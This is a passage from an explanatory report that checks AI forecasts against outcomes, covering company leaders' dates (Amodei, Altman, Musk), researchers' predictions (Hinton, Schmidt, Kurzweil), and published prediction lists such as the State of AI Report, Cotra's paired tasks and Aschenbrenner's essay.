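| Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer |
| Anthropic's blog post of March 2025 | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| The submission to the US government that the post describes | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration", so before January 2029 |

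The blog post cites the essay as its source, but the essay makes a much weaker claim. Redwood thought the last wording implied perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029, and settled on 50% as a fair reading of the early-2027 date.

Redwood then tried to make the prediction testable. It inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things almost without human help: AI research, the remote work of most scientific laboratories, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. Redwood gave it a 6% chance of coming true.

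A test in July 2027 would come too late to be very useful, so Redwood also worked out what should happen before then. It took the schedule from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, and compressed it to 60% of its length so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Date | Research engineers' speed-up | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's engineering work |
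| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | – | All research engineering |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

This is Redwood's reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed it. Redwood's own forecast was three to four times slower. Redwood expected AI in December 2026 to look roughly the way the schedule predicted for March.

By November 2026, the best models could complete tasks from METR's test set that take a person about a working week. Redwood's rule of thumb is to halve METR's figures when estimating performance on real engineering inside an AI company, which gives about two and a half days. That is more than Redwood expected and much less than the many months in the schedule. Redwood had written in advance that if this happened, it would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and that Anthropic should probably expect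 it later.

If the prediction fails in July 2027, it will be because AI isn't capable enough, not because adoption was slow, since Anthropic's wording doesn't require a public release. Parts of the description have already come true. For example, AI has proved unsolved theorems, which is one of Amodei's examples. Because the definition has so many parts, it is easy to claim partial success.

Failure alone would be weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement. A 50% forecast implies a 50% chance of failure and a 6% forecast implies a 94% chance, so failure would favour Redwood's view by a ratio of less than 2. Success would favour Anthropic's by more than 8. The intermediate steps therefore matter a great deal. Redwood said it would have raised its forecast from 6% to about 15% if AI had met the June 2026 targets, which implies a likelihood ratio of nearly 3.

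### Agents and research interns

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" start work that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger counts this prediction as a miss. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives it four out of ten, on the grounds that some companies used agents but the agents had not changed companies' output at scale.

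The two graders seem to agree on the facts. They differ because Altman made two claims in one sentence and hedged both with "may". A handful of agents at a few firms would satisfy "the first AI agents", but a material change in output requires wide use. The second claim failed because adoption was not wide enough. Intelligibberish cites the research firm Gartner's figure that 74% of companies struggled to get AI projects past the trial stage. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity.

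Altman's next dated statement was more accurate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described these as internal goals and warned that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Redwood pointed out that nobody could tell whether OpenAI was stating a forecast or an ambition. The two can differ, because a team can reasonably plan for a date it has only a 30% chance of meeting.

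OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had reached the first goal, an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

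Relying on OpenAI to judge its own success is a serious weakness. Suppose OpenAI has a 95% chance of announcing success if an independent judge would agree, and a 50% chance if the judge would disagree. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which would raise a forecaster's probability of success from 50% to 66%.

OpenAI announced that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents. It doesn't measure how many researchers the agents could replace, or how much of the agents' work was useful. OpenAI cautioned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks, and that people still set research priorities and judged the results.

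Outside evidence makes the claim more believable. If models can complete week-long tasks in METR's tests, they can plausibly complete some well-defined research tasks that take a few days. The prediction probably came true on time by a fairly undemanding definition of "intern".

Engadget, eWeek and Pogorelec's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) all covered the same company post. Engadget's headline attributed the claim to OpenAI, while the other two headlines presented it as fact.

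The 2028 goal will have a similar problem, because its meaning is unsettled. Fortune describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's post describes one that "can work under human supervision". A system might meet one description well before the other, so a forecaster should choose between them now.

### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has given dates for self-driving cars for over a decade. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In October 2016 his goal was for a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year", and expected more than a million of them on the road.

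Tesla missed these dates. It gave no coast-to-coast demonstration in 2017 and had no robotaxi service in 2020. It began a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car's passenger seat to watch for problems.

These predictions failed because the technology wasn't capable enough. Tesla had plenty of willing users, with hundreds of thousands of cars on the road and customers who had paid for self-driving software in advance. The cars handled most driving well but still needed a person ready to take over. A product that works 99% of the time can be very useful for drafting documents, where someone checks the result, but useless for driving a car with no one ready to take over.

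Someone who predicts a milestone for "next year" every year will eventually be right if it ever happens. If the tenth forecast is the correct one, the first nine were wrong. By then the forecast has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the speaker would have made it whether or not the milestone was near. Musk's early dates, given before he had a record to check, deserved more weight than his later ones.

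### Radiologists and mathematicians

Speakers who don't run an AI company have less reason to promote one, though they may still have money or reputation at stake in the field. In 2016 Hinton, who then worked at both the University of Toronto and Google, told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Most later accounts, including AI Forecast Ledger's, omit the ten-year figure.

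The Ledger grades this prediction by headcount, counting it as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage in 2025, so the advice was bad. But Hinton's forecast was about how well AI would read scans, and the profession's growth is only indirect evidence about that. The Ledger also includes a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055, which can't test a prediction for 2021.

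Hinton's actual forecast also failed, though less completely. By 2021, published AI systems could match radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer in screening images, but none could read the full range of scans that a radiologist does. The inference from reading scans to replacing radiologists was even weaker, because radiologists also do procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

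Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, made a bold forecast that turned out much better. In July 2025, on Moonshots (2025), a technology podcast, Schmidt thought it likely that "worldclass mathematicians" that are "AI based" would emerge within a year, and world-class AI programmers within one or two. He argued that mathematics and programming use much more limited languages than ordinary speech, and that AI can practise both without data from the physical world, so generating more practice takes only more electricity.

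Days later, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis nevertheless called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*. They had good reasons. Olympiad problems test skills that are only part of research, and many outstanding mathematicians never did well at them. Both systems scored zero on the hardest problem. As far as Marcus and Davis knew, AI had on its own proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996.

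By April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had called the summer of 2025 the tipping point. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Mathematicians quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, called the result an outstanding achievement and accepted that AI could have original ideas.

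On 19 July 2026, an Anthropic employee announced that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. A year earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had warned that success at Olympiad problems might not lead to progress in research. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the time Buzzard woke up the next morning.

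Whether Schmidt was right depends slightly on when he made the prediction and mostly on what "world-class mathematician" means. Counting from the podcast's release on 17 July 2025, the Jacobian result missed the deadline by two days. He may have spoken some weeks earlier, since the hosts treated a nuclear power deal from early June as recent news. The Erdős result was in time on either date. AI had therefore solved problems that the best people couldn't, which is one meaning of the term, but "world-class mathematician" might also mean a system that chooses good questions and builds theories, and solving a famous problem doesn't show that ability.

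Marcus and Davis mistakenly treated the past record as a limit. One theorem in about thirty years was a reasonable base rate, but the evidence they had just reviewed suggested that conditions were changing. In 2024 DeepMind's system won a silver medal, but it needed people to rewrite the questions and ran over the time limit. In 2025 its successor won gold under the same conditions as the students. Elsewhere in the same article, Marcus and Davis wrote that "only time will tell" whether the result mattered for research. If "pure fantasy" means a 1% probability, the log score penalty is 4.6 when the event happens, whereas saying "I don't know" and assigning 50% would have brought a penalty of 0.7.

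Schmidt also made a longer-range prediction, that every field would have specialised AI "savants" within five years. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (Smith, 2025) quotes a post from the same day in which Schmidt called this "reasonable to predict". On the podcast, he called it "pretty much in the bag". Speakers often sound more certain in conversation than in print, so a forecaster should look for a written version of any striking claim.

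Talks can also mix the speaker's own views with other people's. Schmidt first described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI was about to replace most programming and mathematical work, then gave a personal opinion about mathematicians. When asked about superintelligence arriving in the next few years, Schmidt attributed that date to the same consensus and guessed that superintelligence would take one and a half to two times as long.

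### Do leaders' six months mean six to eighteen?

Todd suggested a similar correction in October 2026, after comparing 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only by a little. Anyone who assumed that what leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

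In other words, the true wait is one to three times as long as the leader says. Here is how this rule does on the company cases:

| Prediction | Made | Original deadline | Deadline if the wait triples | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete autonomy for Teslas | December 2015 | December 2017 | December 2021 | Missed both |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | December 2020 | April 2024 | Missed both |
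| Agents change companies' output | January 2025 | December 2025 | December 2027 | Missed the first |
| AI writes 90% of the code | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 | Depends whose code |
| Powerful AI | March 2025 | March 2027 | March 2031 | Open |
| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | July 2028 | Met on time, according to OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | January 2033 | Open |

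The rule is consistent with the recent cases but fails on both of Musk's. Todd was writing about recent progress in AI, where companies were mostly predicting what software would do, so cars are a hard test. They are still a useful warning, because the rule assumes that the milestone will happen, and some things companies announce never do.

A threefold margin is also much easier to satisfy over long periods. Tripling a six-month wait adds a year, but tripling the wait for OpenAI's automated researcher adds almost five years. That extends the prediction to 2033, which is of little help to someone planning for 2028.

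If Todd's range is taken literally and six-month predictions come true at times spread evenly between six and 18 months, almost none will have come true by the six-month deadline, and half will have by 12 months. A forecaster should therefore usually put the chance that a company meets its stated date below 50%, but give it a good chance of getting there a year or so later. OpenAI's research intern is an exception, perhaps because the company controlled the definition.

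Todd's comparison between groups covers 18 months of fast progress, which favours anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. If progress had been slow, the superforecasters might have come first and the company leaders last. Leaders' dates are probably most useful as the early end of a range, with surveys and tournaments used to estimate the middle.

### Measured reports and what leaders say about them

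When a company publishes a measurement, outsiders can check it and compare it with the next report. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

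Just over a month later, DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true. AI could be contributing a lot while research gets harder, so the company needs the help just to keep up its old pace. Things could also have changed in the few weeks between the statements. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting any use of AI in research as self-improvement, while the report was about whether the rate of progress had changed.

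The report should move a forecast more than the interview. It gave the measured trend in an index, and a later report can show whether that trend has changed. The interview gave a cause but not the size of its effect. DeepMind had incentives in both cases, since "AI isn't building itself yet" reassures regulators and "self-improvement is a major factor" impresses investors and customers. But it is much easier to adjust the emphasis of an interview than the slope of an index that colleagues and rivals will see again next year.

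The report also shows why Amodei's 90% was a poor measure. At DeepMind, AI could write most of the code while people were still involved in nearly nine out of ten changes, and the pace of progress stayed almost the same.

Outside assessment should be stronger evidence than a company's own report, if the assessor can publish what it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) nearly meets that condition. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions and reveal where Anthropic had made cuts.

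Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of data they can't see. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. Even so, the conclusions are better evidence than OpenAI's assessment of its own research intern, because Anthropic couldn't rewrite them.

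### Revenue

Revenue seems to be the most reliable kind of company evidence, because customers have to pay. It is a good measure of adoption, and forecasters have tended to underestimate it, as respondents to AI Digest's survey did for 2025. Redwood, which doubted Anthropic's dates, expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July 2026.

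Revenue figures are difficult to compare because companies count revenue in different ways. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's does. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for access to a model and the provider keeps $30, the model's developer can report revenue of $100 or $70. Either is defensible if the developer explains which it means.

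The method of counting partners' sales can change which company ranks higher. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September at around $65 billion. With partners' sales counted in full for both companies, OpenAI was ahead at $70 billion. Its figure without counting them in full was $50 billion, which would put it behind Anthropic's $65 billion. A question about which company earns more would need to specify how to count these sales.

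Annualised revenue also depends on the length of the period used. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion annualised. Multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve gives a higher figure when sales are growing. OpenAI's annualised revenue in early autumn could therefore be given as $40 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion, and a prediction of "at least $60 billion by the end of September" could have resolved either way.

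At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue figure was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI responded that it was "rapidly growing", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier, so growth over the year had been very fast even if the last two months were flat. A forecaster predicting revenue for next spring should give the recent months more weight than the company's description of its growth.

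Revenue also can't show whether customers would pay enough to cover the costs. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue. High sales at a loss are good evidence that people want the product, but weaker evidence that companies can keep paying for the computing power their longer-range predictions depend on.

### Contracts and confident remarks

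Spending plans help answer that last question, since a company that signs a long contract expects to need what it is buying. Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from Constellation Energy, which plans to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 2028. Meta signed a 20-year nuclear contract with Constellation in 2025. Schmidt suggested on the podcast that new nuclear plants would take 20 years to build.

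Because these deals are expensive, they are credible evidence of demand for computing. They are much weaker evidence of what the computers will be able to do, since Microsoft could use the same electricity for its ordinary cloud business if AI progress stalled. Dates in such plans also depend on builders and regulators. Schmidt cited an estimate that the US would need another 92 gigawatts of power for AI, about the output of 92 large nuclear plants, when the country had built two in 30 years. If a model needs a new power station, forecasting its arrival therefore starts with estimating when the station will be finished.

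A company's spending on equipment is another check on its forecasts. Schmidt described companies spending $50 billion on data centres that lose their value within three or four years. That comes to between $12.5 billion and $17 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff. A company that spends this much needs large revenue soon, so the spending is some evidence that its leaders believe their forecasts. It also gives them a strong reason to persuade everyone else to believe them.

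This matters most for remarks about AGI, which often have no measurement or contract behind them. Between autumn 2024 and January 2025, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all became more confident that AGI was close. Hassabis went from "as soon as 10 years" to "probably three to five years away". They were probably responding to some of the same evidence, because OpenAI had just announced o3 and all three companies were working on similar reasoning models. A forecaster who had already taken the o3 results into account should have become only slightly more confident with each remark.

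## Published prediction lists checked item by item

Someone who publishes a list of predictions commits to every item in advance, so a grader can count the failures as well as the successes. Famous statements by company leaders can't show how often those leaders are right, because nobody recorded the rest of their predictions. A list only partly solves this problem, because its author still chooses which items to include and often grades them too.

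### Eight years of the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review of AI research, business and politics. Since 2018 each edition has ended with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later the authors grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, and publish a one-line reason. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. They have graded 69 predictions so far:

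| List | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate | With half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
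| **All** | **69** | **33** | **13** | **23** | **48%** | **57%** |

The rule for partial hits matters most for the 2025 list, which scores lowest of the eight if only full hits count. If partial hits also counted, it would score 70%, the same as the 2023 and 2024 lists, and the total for all years would rise to 67%.

State of AI Report gave two of its partial grades too early. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every item with its grade and reason, gives a partial to the prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections, although the November vote had not yet taken place. Two years earlier, State of AI Report did the same with a prediction that an AI media company would face an investigation over the 2024 election, giving the reason "Not yet, but there's still time." It should have left both items open.

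The authors have also sorted their results by subject, for the 59 predictions they had graded by July 2026. Two of these had a category to themselves, and the other 57 divide as follows:

| Subject | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 67% |
| Biology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Safety | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
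| Media | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 38% |

They conclude that they predict what the technology and its builders will do better than what dealmakers and governments will do. The evidence about deals is suggestive, since several misses were predicted company takeovers that never happened. The evidence about governments is weak, because policy and geopolitics together score 55%, close to the 59% for all subjects. In a group of four predictions, changing a single grade can also move the score by 25 points.

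### Checking the authors' own grades

The authors publish their reasons, so readers can see that some of the grading is generous. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many. It missed both conditions, but the authors graded the prediction a hit because the model "almost matched" the record.

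Another hit from the same year was the prediction that AI agents would surpass human performance in large and rich game environments. It was graded a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction". A third hit was about a large AI company and a maker of chips for running models. According to the scorecard, the next edition broadened this item to "acquires or builds", although the report's rules forbid editing predictions after publication.

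They have also graded themselves harshly. In 2022 they predicted that the chipmaker NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation working on AGI. NVIDIA invested in several, and they gave themselves only partial credit because it wasn't just one.

If the three generously graded hits were counted as misses and the NVIDIA item as a hit, there would be 31 hits, and the hit rate would fall from 48% to 45%. A full outside audit might find more grades to change. On this evidence, though, lenient grading affects the hit rate less than how partials are counted.

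### Kurzweil's two report cards

Self-grading made a much larger difference for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He reported that 86% were correct or essentially correct.

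Armstrong and colleagues divided the same predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. The volunteers made 531 judgements, of which 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". They couldn't classify the remaining 11%. That makes 42% true or weakly true, about half of Kurzweil's own figure, even though the volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011.

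Much of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counts this as correct because people carry music players and phones in their pockets. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which is correct if cameras and music players count as portable computers, as Kurzweil argues. The 12 predictions he rated "essentially correct" hadn't come true yet, but he expected them to within a few years and thought that close enough for a book organised by decades.

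Armstrong and colleagues considered a 42% success rate impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead. They were more worried by Kurzweil's self-assessment, because someone who sees almost no errors in his predictions has little to learn from. They advise paying more attention to Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, than to his judgement.

The 2019 predictions were less accurate. Armstrong recruited 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. They judged statements true or weakly true about 24% of the time and plainly false half the time. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false, including predictions of phone calls with three-dimensional images and a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

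These percentages are shares of judgements, not of predictions. Luu, a software engineer who has checked the track records of many futurists, objects that adding up votes is a poor measure of how many predictions came true, since volunteers could skip statements. When Luu averaged the votes for each 2019 prediction, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". Averaging probably errs in the other direction, by undercounting true predictions. If 70% of volunteers call a prediction true and 30% call it false, the average is 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true". Reporting how many predictions most volunteers considered true would avoid both problems.

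Luu also graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found that 7% were correct. The list was a different selection of predictions, and Luu graded it more strictly, counting near misses as wrong. So Kurzweil's published accuracy ranges from 7% to 86%, and either figure alone reflects the grader's choices more than Kurzweil's record.

### Many people's predictions for 2025

*2025 in AI predictions*, by the LessWrong user jessicata, collects notable statements by many people and evaluates 11 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and nine were false or probably false.

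Eight of the nine predictions overestimated AI. One was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within months, and another was that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. The exception was jessicata's own 2023 prediction that AI might solve a certain word puzzle but would probably fail at a similar task that people find easy.

This seems to contradict the surveys and tournaments, in which most people underestimated AI. The likely reason is publication bias, which also affects predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. As jessicata points out, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress.

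Some verdicts also depend on how people interpret the prediction. Commenters disagreed about what Amodei meant by "the code", and another author pointed out that a prediction in the collection hadn't expired yet.

### Cotra's pairs for 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR designed a list that makes errors easier to diagnose. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she named an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

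She checked the list on 13 August, again on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Field | 80% item | Status | 20% item | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Arrange a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Arrange a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
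| Designing games | Make a basic visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make an outstanding text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference | Unclear |

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, where several systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions. It was roughly on schedule in organising and video. Grouping the tasks in pairs made this pattern easier to see than a single list of ten unrelated tasks would have.

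The deadline is 31 December, and the final score depends heavily on three items: the party, the four-minute video and the mathematics paper. If the other seven stay as they were in August, Cotra's Brier score could be anywhere from 0.04, which is excellent, to 0.22, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave only probabilities of 80% and 20% would expect 0.16.

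It is unclear whether AI has met the prediction about writing a paper, because the word "write" is open to interpretation. Cotra, thinking of the mathematics, felt in August that AI had met the prediction "in spirit". But the item requires AI to write a paper from scratch, and several people told her that AI couldn't yet explain its research well enough. AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October, which strengthens the case for a yes, but someone will still have to decide what "write" requires.

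The party prediction is unclear for a different reason. In January Cotra thought an exact limit on computing costs wouldn't matter much, because AI could usually do a task cheaply or not at all. By August she suspected that AI could organise a child's party if someone spent more on setting up and running the AI than the party is worth. A budget in the original item would have settled this. Cotra also used two AI models, Fable and Sol, for much of the checking, and they gave different answers about the party. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it.

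One item, on *Slay the Spire 2*, changed between the two posts. The standard in January was "a top player". In August it was a top player who has practised for 50 hours, which is an easier target. AI had met neither standard by August, so the change did not affect the grade.

Cotra thinks she set the two thresholds in the video pair too close together. Making four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film, so AI could go from failing both items to passing both within a few months. Checking the pair would then provide little information about the pace of progress.

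### An essay with open deadlines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". A scorecard for its second anniversary divided the essay into eight predictions:

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
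| Computing power and better algorithms each improve AI training about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment speeds up towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of the forecast |
| Open-source models fade and US companies keep a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself in 2027–29 | Too early |
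| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

A prediction rated "on track" has not yet come true. Two years of a trend continuing is evidence that it may last, but the boldest predictions are still open. The verdict on college graduates relies mainly on benchmarks, including a score of about 83% on GDPval, which tests self-contained tasks rather than whole jobs. Interim verdicts can also go out of date quickly. The scorecard put AI revenue well behind the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July.

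The one clear failure depends on how broadly the grader reads the essay. Open models had not faded, since the best were three to six months behind the best closed ones. But the most capable models were still proprietary, so a reader objected that the prediction was a miss, but not a clear one. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. Protecting AI secrets gives a country a lasting advantage only if rivals can't build something similar a few months later. Counting this as one error in eight therefore understates its importance.

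The scorecard lists the evidence that would change each verdict, a practice other graders could copy. For example, the open-source verdict would go back to "open" if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

### How items fail

Many predictions graded as misses got the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The report graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. One forecaster in jessicata's collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, nine months after the deadline. Both predictions are still misses because the date was part of the claim.

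An item can also get the trend right and the company wrong. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that strong research results from Apple would speed up interest in personal AI that runs on a phone or laptop. The report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* explains that interest did grow, but small models from other developers drove it. Apple delayed its new version of the Siri assistant and agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to power it. The prediction relied on good research papers as evidence that Apple would soon have a good product. It also combined two forecasts. If the trend has an 80% chance and Apple has a 30% chance of leading it, the chance of both is 24%.

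Vague wording leaves the grader to decide what the author meant. The forecasters graded their 2018 prediction that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion" as partial, and admitted that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". They counted money for Anthropic toward their 2022 prediction that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", although Anthropic also builds some of the most capable models. Some wording is still vague in their 2026 edition, where one of the nine open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

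Some thresholds seem chosen for effect. A 2021 list predicted that the market value of ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would reach $500 billion. A year later it was about $165 billion. A startling round number attracts readers, but such a large miss shows only that the forecast was far too high. Several thresholds, each with its own probability, would have shown what the forecasters thought likely.

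Other predictions have already come true when they are written. In October 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the US Billboard chart or a Spotify list of hits. The report later marked this correct because a song called "Heart on My Sleeve" "already did this", but that song came out in April 2023, six months before the prediction. The only other evidence it gave was an AI song that reached number 27 in Germany, a chart the prediction didn't cover. A quick search before publication would have caught the problem, and the same check would have removed several milestones from AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

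Readers can't learn much from a failed prediction when the list leaves out the reasons for it. Someone in jessicata's collection predicted "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year", referring to a very hard benchmark. The best score was about 37%. Because the prediction came without a reason, readers can't tell whether the forecaster extended a trend, expected a particular model or guessed.

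A prediction can also come true for a reason its author never considered. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019 but true for much of 2020, because of the pandemic rather than the technology he had in mind.

When forecasters publish their reasons, readers can catch mistakes before the deadline. Cotra's January list gives a median of $110 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, and describes this as roughly a fivefold increase. But the starting figure was $30.5 billion, so $110 billion is only a 3.6-fold increase, and a fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. Either the forecast or the reason needs correcting, which readers could not have known from the $110 billion figure alone.

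### Several conditions in one item

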